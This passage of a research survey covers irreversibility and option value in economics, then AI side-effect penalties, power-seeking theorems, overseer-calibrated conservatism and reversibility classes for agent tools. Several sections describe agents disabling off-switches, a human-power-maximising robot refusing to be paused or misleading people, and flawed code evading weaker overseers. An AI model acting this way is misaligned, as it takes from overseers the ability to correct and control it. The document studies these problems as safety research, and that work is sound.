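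A trial may be better still. Suppose the company can carry out a tenth of the project now, and the result shows how the rest would turn out. The trial gains 10 or loses 8, so it is worth 1 on average. If it succeeds, the company carries out the other nine tenths later, and this option is worth 0.9 × ½ × 90 = 40.5. The total is 41.5, far more than the 10 from doing everything at once. Fisher and Krutilla cite a similar result by Miller and Lad, who found in 1982 that some development can be optimal because of the information it provides, even if it may turn out to be an irreversible mistake.

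This works only if the trial is small and its results come in time. Fisher and Krutilla point out that nobody can test the effects of carbon dioxide on one part of the atmosphere, because the atmosphere cannot be divided into plots. Their other example is the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, which damage the ozone layer. Most of the gas escapes only after people scrap the refrigerators, and the skin cancers come later still. By the time anyone observes the harm, more is already due to follow. A company that offers a new AI model to a few customers over the internet can end the trial if something goes wrong. If it gives those customers the model's weights instead, any one of them can share the weights with everyone, so the trial is no smaller than a full release.

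The case for waiting also weakens if people can pay to undo the step. Suppose the company in the example could withdraw after a bad result and limit its total loss to 8. Acting now would then be worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 8 = 46, slightly more than waiting. The prospect of learning favours acting early here because the company will find out in time whether to withdraw. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows more generally that if restoring a natural resource costs a fixed amount per unit, better information later can raise or lower the best level of use today.

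Often nobody knows whether a change will be reversible. Mäler proves that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, the best amount of development in that case is less than if the change were certainly reversible and more than if it were certainly irreversible. The more likely the change is to be irreversible, the less development is justified. A planner therefore doesn't have to prove that a step is irreversible before allowing for the possibility.

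### Precautions that cannot be undone

In the examples so far, doing nothing keeps the options open. But precautions often have sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how this complicates decisions about pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, because they could not remove the gas later. They may also want to spend less on equipment for controlling emissions, because the money would be wasted if the danger turned out to be small. Irreversibility and the prospect of learning can therefore be reasons for either stricter or looser emission controls.

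Suppose a precaution costs 30, which nobody can recover, and there is an even chance that people need it to prevent a harm of 100. If they can wait one period to find out and still prevent all of the harm, they pay only when necessary. With the same discount factor, the expected cost of waiting is ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 30 for acting at once. Now suppose that in the dangerous case, half of the harm can no longer be prevented after one period. Waiting then adds an expected harm of 25, for a total of 38.5, so it is better to act at once. People learn the same amount by waiting in both cases, but in the second they can prevent less of the harm once they know.

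*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes this dispute in climate policy. Some argued for "wait and learn", to avoid committing money before the science was clearer. The American judge Richard Posner argued instead that modest cuts in emissions would buy an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein objects that Posner left out the irreversible costs of the cuts themselves. Cutting fossil fuel use may also lead countries to build nuclear power stations, which have irreversible risks of their own. Sunstein still sides with Posner on climate change, because the losses from warming seem large enough to justify the expense. His conclusion depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, since irreversibility alone cannot settle the question.

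### Decisions about how much to do

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, whether people measure the benefits in money or in utility, the economist's measure of how well off someone is. It can fail for the many decisions that are about how much to do. Larry Epstein found a condition in 1980 that helps to decide these cases, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. Let *J*(*x*, *ξ*) be the highest benefit people can still expect later if they chose *x* at the start and now hold the beliefs *ξ*, a list of probabilities. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* is the later benefit of having done slightly more at the start. If this slope is a concave function of *ξ*, its average over the beliefs people might come to hold is no higher than its value at their average belief, so better information never increases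 the best *x*. If the slope is convex, better information never reduces the best *x*.

In Epstein's example of a failure, a person divides their wealth over three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return. Savings from the second earn an uncertain return, which the person learns something about before deciding how much to save in that period. The prospect of learning increases first-period saving if the person readily shifts consumption from one period to another, because saving more at the start leaves more to invest if the return turns out to be high. But if they strongly prefer to consume similar amounts in each period, it reduces first-period saving. Better information will help them use their wealth well later, and they bring part of this gain forward by spending more now.

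A similar condition applies to prevention. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how much people should consume of a good that may cause future damage if science will later reveal more about that damage. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence exceeds twice absolute risk aversion. For a utility function *u*, absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and measures how much someone dislikes risk. Prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″ and measures how much more they save when the future is riskier. For a common type of utility function, risk aversion at consumption *c* is *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, where *γ* is a constant, so the condition becomes *γ* < 1.

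Narain and colleagues think that such results make the irreversibility effect seem more fragile than it is. They argue that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, and that the effect holds in the standard case where the benefits of an investment simply add up over time. In their simulations of the saving problem, the effect failed only if people were unwilling to shift consumption between periods, and a dislike of risk alone did not make it fail. Narain and colleagues consider this unwillingness a special case, but many economic models assume it. The exception probably matters little for a single forest or factory, but it could matter for decisions that change how much a whole society can consume, as decisions about the pace of AI development might.

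Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found in 1997 that, in a two-period model of global warming, the prospect of learning more later can affect early emissions differently depending on the form of the utility function and how the uncertainty is resolved. In a model where emissions cannot fall below zero, this limit matters only if people may later want to go below it. If they would always choose to emit something, they can make up for having emitted too much by emitting less later.

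Doing less is not always the flexible choice either. In another of Epstein's examples, a company has to choose how many machines to have before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers once it does. Narain and colleagues show that if workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machines leaves the company the widest range of possible output. If workers can't easily replace them, a large stock leaves the widest range. So one has to work out which choice is flexible before asking whether the prospect of learning favours flexibility.

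### What later influence remains

In a trivial sense, every act is irreversible. Sunstein remarks that an afternoon of tennis is gone forever, and so is the time during which an oil field stayed closed. If irreversibility in this sense were a reason for caution, it would count against every action and every delay.

Fisher and Krutilla classify decisions by whether people can later change the consequences. A manufacturer who produces too much this month cannot unmake the goods, but can make fewer next month. A factory that is too large is harder to correct, because the owner cannot quickly turn it back into money. Still, one surplus factory hardly matters to society as a whole. By contrast, if legislators let a power company generate electricity from Yellowstone National Park's hot water, the underground pressure eventually drops too low for the geysers to erupt, and no later law can restore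 them. If they protect the geysers instead, a later legislature can still repeal the law and use the water.

Both decisions are in the past, but only the first leaves later legislatures a choice between two futures. Option value therefore depends on how much influence people still have over the outcomes they care about, and what they must give up to use it. This is a matter of degree. Weisbrod already noted that there is a case for option value where restoration is possible but too expensive or slow. An option is also worth less if its holders would not use it well. Sunstein's example of someone better off with fewer choices is Ulysses, who gave up his freedom of movement to get past the Sirens.

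Lost flexibility is the first of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm. The second is the loss of something that has no substitute, such as a species or a wild river. An artificial watercourse might carry the same water and please the same visitors, but it would not have the river's history. Sunstein considers the first conception the better fit for climate change and the second for extinction. A harm can be irreversible in the second sense even when there is nothing left to learn, and so no option value to lose. The extinction of tigers would be just as final if everybody had known in advance what tigers were worth. A permanent loss of control over AI systems would be irreversible in both senses, since people could no longer act on what they learned and no payment could replace their say over the future.

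Something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. People limit what they will spend to protect a species or even to keep a friend, and a precaution can itself destroy something irreplaceable. Sunstein's second conception therefore gives no rule for how much to spend on prevention, but it does explain why people may object to a permanent loss even when an economist has counted every cost and found the compensation sufficient.

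## Can an AI system be built to leave options open?

An AI system that acts on its own can use up option value before anyone notices, for example by deleting the only copy of a file to free up disk space. Its designers could forbid this, but they can't list every possible mistake in advance. Since about 2018, researchers have tried a more general approach, in which they measure how much remains possible after an action and penalise the system for changing it.

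Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, and it expresses a goal. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay, so later ones count for less. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect from that state onwards. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same total if the agent starts with action *a*. Researchers can also calculate these values for a goal the agent is not pursuing, to measure attainable utility, which is how well the agent could achieve that goal if it tried.

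Reward functions tend to leave things out. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its way. Designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that this is futile if the robot has already destroyed something that the right goal requires, such as expensive factory equipment. They wanted an agent that keeps the right goal achievable without being told what that goal is.

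### Relative reachability

At the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *s* is the state after the action, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s*′, and *β* is a weight that the designers choose. A ban on all irreversible actions would be too strict, because it would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can allow the agent to break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large, and still deter it from breaking a vase in its path to save a few seconds.

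Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. By that measure every irreversible action is equally bad, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues looked at all the states an agent might want to reach. They defined the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*^*N*]

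where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over all policies. A state that the agent can never reach counts as 0. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), *R* is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach *y*. If nothing is left to chance, the states from which this probability is 1 form the capture basin of *y*.

The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, where |*S*| is the number of states:

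*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

Under relative reachability, an action that cuts the agent off from 20 out of 100 states it could otherwise have reached with certainty has an undiscounted penalty of 0.2. In one of the test worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back. But the sideways push is also irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else.

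This calculation compares every state with every other, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs. It also gives all states equal weight, although people care much more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states and learning the weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one. The agent calculates how much an action would change its ability to achieve each of these goals, compared with doing nothing (∅):

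Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R* is the task reward. Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. The weight *λ* roughly expresses how wrong the designers think the task reward might be. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, the method becomes a version of relative reachability.

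Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but makes one of the goals impossible. A detour earns 0.9 and affects none of them.

| Action | Task reward | Value of the auxiliary goals | Scaled penalty | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 10/30 = 1/3 | 1 − *λ*/3 |
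| Detour | 0.9 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

The detour is better if 0.9 is more than 1 − *λ*/3, or when *λ* exceeds 0.3. Without the detour, the agent would take the shortcut unless *λ* was above 3. The method does not rule out any particular damage, and *λ* determines how much damage the agent will accept to complete a task.

Protecting three arbitrary goals can protect a fourth that nobody wrote down if all four depend on the same things. For example, a working machine can make many kinds of product, so breaking it reduces the value of many goals at once. If the values of different goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the machine.

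Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. Penalizing gains helps ensure that designers can correct an agent, although they should welcome one that becomes better at achieving the right goal. Suppose an agent that does nothing will soon be switched off, so each of the three goals is worth only 1, and disabling the off-switch would raise each value to 10. A penalty on losses alone would be zero. The AUP penalty would be 27, or 9 after dividing by the scale of 3. With *λ* = 0.5, disabling the switch would reduce the agent's reward by 4.5, far more than it could gain from a task worth 1.

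However, the formula also penalises improvements. The agent gets the same penalty for a repair that raises each value from 5 to 10 as for damage that lowers each value from 5 to 0. Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can make an agent worse at producing the changes people want.

### The choice of baseline

An obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent starts, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen anyway. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would put the starting state out of reach, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

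Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer then eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. However, this baseline can lead to a problem called offsetting. For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every moment the vase stays intact counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

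Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that avoids both problems. At each step, the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is no penalty left to offset. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would also break if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized.

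An off-switch raises the same difficulty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. *Q*(*s*, ∅) is the value of idling for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible, which means disabling the switch at the next opportunity. Disabling it now therefore seems to make hardly any difference. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 1 instead of 250.

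To fix this, the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues compared the two projections at a single later step, which misses any effect after that step. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over the whole future, giving later ones less weight. Both versions need a model that predicts the consequences correctly.

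Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so measured against that baseline, it would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task. The problem would be worse for an AI system that already runs a hospital's rota, billing and triage, because inaction there could be the most harmful choice.

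### Tests in small worlds

Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, simple computer worlds made of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated each test 20 times. They tried eight penalty weights and reported the best. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led to the desired behaviour in the sushi, vase and box worlds. The penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed in the box world with every baseline they used. In a world with an off-switch, they compared the agent's effects with permanent inaction. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains.

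Turner and colleagues built five test worlds, in which an agent might push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back, or stop a pallet unrelated to its task. Completing the task added 1 point to a score hidden from the agent, and a side effect subtracted 2. The agents had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals, and *λ* was 0.67. Turner and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which mattered.

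| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, compared with permanent inaction | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP without forward projection | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
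| AUP, compared with permanent inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |

Only the full method passed every test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them all too if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the results support these two choices more than they support using goals instead of states. Five random goals were enough in the crate world, which suggests that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

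Turner and colleagues also found a limit to how cautious designers can make the agent. Reaching the goal ended the round, after which the agent could earn no reward on any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, so finishing the task was worth 1 − *λ*, and the agent never finished when *λ* was above 1.

### A larger test: SafeLife

These gridworlds have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test and said that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread. An agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Changes to the green patterns nearby don't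 affect the reward, but the side-effect score measures how far these patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. With billions of possible states, an agent could not have learned to pursue a goal that assigned a random reward to each one. Instead, the agent wandered about for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. This number, which nobody had designed to mean anything, became the only auxiliary reward. In most tasks the agent then spent a million steps learning how to maximise it and 3.9 million steps learning the task itself with the AUP penalty. Its results compare as follows with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

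| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted. But in tasks where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually got no reward. AUP penalises an agent only lightly for moving a crate that it can later put back, so the agent has more freedom to do its task.

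Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why this worked. One auxiliary goal was enough, and four or eight gave worse results, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. When they generated the goal by a cruder random method, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. Random goals can therefore work, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight. It became more cautious at five times the usual weight and stopped moving at still higher weights.

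In the main comparison, the agents were tested in the worlds they had trained in, and the results varied with the set of worlds. The method also limits only what the agent has learned to do by the end of training, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes along the way. This is acceptable in a simulator, but if a mistake would be irreversible, the agent would have to be trained somewhere it could not make that mistake.

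### Overseers instead of auxiliary goals

An agent built on a language model has no list of states, and nobody can calculate its optimal *Q*-values for a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. The agent chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus *λ* times this penalty.

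Their method also adjusts *λ* as the agent works:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* · (loss − *α*)

The loss is 0 after a harmless action and up to 1 after a harmful one, *α* is the long-run rate of harm that the designers will accept, and *η* scales each adjustment to *λ*. With *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, so violations make up 5% of actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches *α* or less if the default is safe and a sufficiently high *λ* always leads the agent to choose it.

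In ten runs of a text adventure game, an agent without oversight committed ethical violations such as theft or betrayal in 21.5% of its steps. With oversight that aimed to hold violations to 5%, 10% or 15% of steps, the actual rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent earned about as much in the game at the 15% target as it did without oversight, and about a quarter less at the 5% target. In a separate programming test, weaker overseers also limited how often a stronger agent's deliberately flawed code got through.

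However, the method adjusts its level of caution based on the harm it fails to prevent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. A target rate of theft makes sense in a game, where the agent can keep playing and improve, but after a permanent loss of control there might be nobody left to raise *λ*.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Agents may also keep options open without any penalty, because options are useful to them. Philosophers and computer scientists have long suspected that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid shutdown for this reason, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it. They define the power of a state as the average value it offers over many possible reward functions:

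Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient.

An agent at a fork can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right, where it can choose between two places and stay in one of them forever. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for a single outcome and 2/3 for the better of two, so going right gives the agent more power.

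Going right, which leaves two of the three outcomes open, is also the best choice for most goals. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Going left is best in two of them and going right in four. The theorem generalises this to any choice where the outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger side as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, one wrong move may lead to "game over" while the others leave thousands of possible futures. If there were exactly 1,000, an early death would be best in only one in 1,001 rearrangements.

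Keeping options open is not safe in itself. An agent usually has the same reason to stop people from switching it off as it has to leave a vase intact, since both keep more outcomes available to it.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent sees all of them and acts perfectly. The general result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, without discounting later rewards. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. They also point out that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them by shuffling numbers. In the fork example, a designer who gives the highest reward to being switched off gets an agent that goes left.

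*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, showed that the agent doesn't have to see everything or act perfectly, as the earlier result assumed. What matters is that its decision-making process is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. According to Turner's website, turntrout, this covers even agents that choose the plan whose expected utility is closest to a random number.

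Turner has since become more cautious about the original theorem. In a later post on turntrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading and says the paper makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. Reward shapes an agent during training, but the resulting agent may care about something else. The paper now has a footnote explaining that reward functions sometimes roughly describe a trained agent's goals, as in chess, and sometimes do not. AUP has the same weakness. Turner said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that it does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the objective it was trained on.

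An agent may not seek power even if power would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals, the claim that many agents would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it until humanity was permanently disempowered. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because fairness and other people also matter. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish the strongest claim.

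This distinction is sound. A reward function can include fairness and the law, so the theorem allows for agents like Thorstad, but their reward functions are only a few of the many rearrangements it covers. The theorem does not show how often training produces such agents. Thorstad's evidence that training often would is weaker. The language model GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, refused and gave moral reasons, but a good answer to a direct question does not show what a model would do in the middle of a long task.

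### Whose options stay open?

The most serious objection to relative reachability and AUP is that they measure what the agent can still do, while a point of no return for humanity depends on what people can still do. An agent that changes the lock on a storeroom and keeps the only code receives no penalty if it can still do everything there that it could before, even though everyone else has lost access.

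The agent's options are also available to people only as long as people can correct the agent, because they can then give it a better goal and have it achieve whatever it still can. This is why the off-switch test matters so much. Turner and colleagues designed AUP with the situation in mind where people can still correct the agent.

An agent's power does not always come at other people's expense. Turner and colleagues wrote in the power-seeking paper that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. But they cited experiments with empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence later states, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Computer agents behaved like enemies when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it.

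It matters whose empowerment an agent maximises. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that an agent with high empowerment should avoid its own destruction and any actions that narrow its later options. This would give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. Empowerment also measures how much influence someone has, but not what they can do with it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged, because one set of possible states has taken the place of another.

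### An objective based on human power

Jobst Heitzig, who had earlier worked on the classification of shelters, lakes and backwaters, has developed an alternative with Ram Potham. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system whose only objective is to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The system doesn't try to work out which of these goals a person has, since goals change and are hard to infer. It does need a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their mistakes, habits and social norms.

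Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of the objective from a list of conditions that a measure of power should meet. A goal is a set of states in which a person has what they want. For every possible goal *g*, the robot estimates *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. The power of person *h*, measured in bits, is then

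*I*ₕ = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can achieve any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the squared probabilities add up to 8 × ¼ = 2, and the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

To combine the power of several people, the robot uses

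*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* *I*ₕ)

where a larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose that *ξ* = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so that the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so *P* falls however much the other gains. A person's last choice between two options is thus safe from a trade with one other person. But it is not safe from a trade with two. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5, and taking everything from one of them raises *P* as long as the others both end up with more than 2 bits. A higher *ξ* protects people against larger groups, but no finite value protects them against groups of any size.

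The complete objective also combines different times and possible outcomes, giving extra weight to those in which people have little power. The robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, rather than always taking the one with the highest score. It does this because the measure may have missed something important, and pursuing the measure to the limit could destroy whatever it missed.

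The 2025 paper includes one experiment. In a small gridworld, a locked door separated a person from the place they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which place that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that useful behaviour can result from the objective alone. But the gridworld had only one person, and giving them more power never caused harm. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

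Heitzig and Potham also worked out how such a robot would behave in some simple situations. It would limit how many options it offers, because people who have too many make more mistakes. It would ask for confirmation before obeying some orders. In one example, a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, the chance rises to about 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation would lower it slightly.

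Other consequences are less welcome. A robot that does research and shares its findings might gain more power than people do, because only the robot can understand some of the findings. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs would help them cooperate. Errors in its model of the world could lead it to overestimate people's power. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for such failures.

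The robot might also refuse to let people pause it. In the 2026 paper, a person has more power with the robot's help than without it. The robot can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It would usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It would leave the pause button working in most cases, but not if it expected people to use either button too often or if they would lose too much power without its help. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when it calculated that refusing increased human power.

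The measure of human power counts what people can achieve with the robot's cooperation, so someone who gets everything they ask for counts as powerful even if they would be helpless alone. The more people depend on the robot, the more power they would lose during a pause, and the stronger the robot's reason to prevent one. But if the robot's estimate was wrong, people would need the pause button to correct it. AUP, by contrast, discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch but does not measure what people can do. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may at any time start to act randomly or even against human power, which would give it a reason to make sure that people can manage without it.

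## Can AI agents tell which actions can be undone?

Agents built on language models now send emails, edit databases and book flights. Nobody can calculate which states of an office remain reachable after an email, as relative reachability would require. In 2026 several groups of researchers therefore took a simpler approach and sorted actions by whether someone can undo them, and at what cost. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes. An agent that looks after someone's email can take actions from all of them:

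| Class | How to undo the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | There is nothing to undo | Reading old messages to find the date of a meeting |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Saving a draft, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A second action leads to an acceptable state, at a cost | Sending colleagues the wrong date, then a correction |
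| Irreversible | Nothing leads to an acceptable state at a tolerable cost | Sending a secret price list to a competitor |

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can correct it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete it. A correction can fix a wrong date but not a leaked secret, so the right classification depends on what the message contains and who receives it.

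Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Many email programs let the sender recall a message. If the program holds each message for ten seconds before sending it, a recall in that time meets all three conditions. A recall from the recipient's inbox fails the third, even if it removes the message.

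### What the tools allow

People often change their minds while an agent is working. In one of Zhai and colleagues' test runs, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had taken nine steps. Earlier steps that had no effect on the world can be abandoned without loss, and reversible ones only take effort to undo. A step that conflicts with the new plan causes an unavoidable loss if it is compensable, and prevents the agent from carrying out the new plan in full if it is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". They argue that only different tools, such as a booking system that accepts cancellations, can reduce the effort and losses, because even a more capable model cannot unsend an email.

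The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes. It covers only actions that the agent has already taken, so a better planner can still help, for example by booking the restaurant last. Zhai and colleagues also claim that if a quarter of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of its actions will on average have unavoidable costs. This is true only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as the others, but an agent may read a hundred messages for each one it sends.

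In their experiments, undoing fewer actions saved work with little difference in quality. The experiments covered 1,008 runs of simulated office tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, and the user's new instruction always contradicted a compensable action that the agent had already taken. Another language model judged the results. Going back only as far as the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 and discarded 0.78 steps per run. Undoing everything possible and starting again scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41 steps. Ignoring the new instruction scored 1.99.

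The simulated tools came labeled by class. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools with AI help, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of these 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

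Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo procedures. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A procedure that compared all three versions of the file kept the colleague's change, but if both edits were on the same line, it left the file alone and deferred the decision. The outcome can also depend on the program. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

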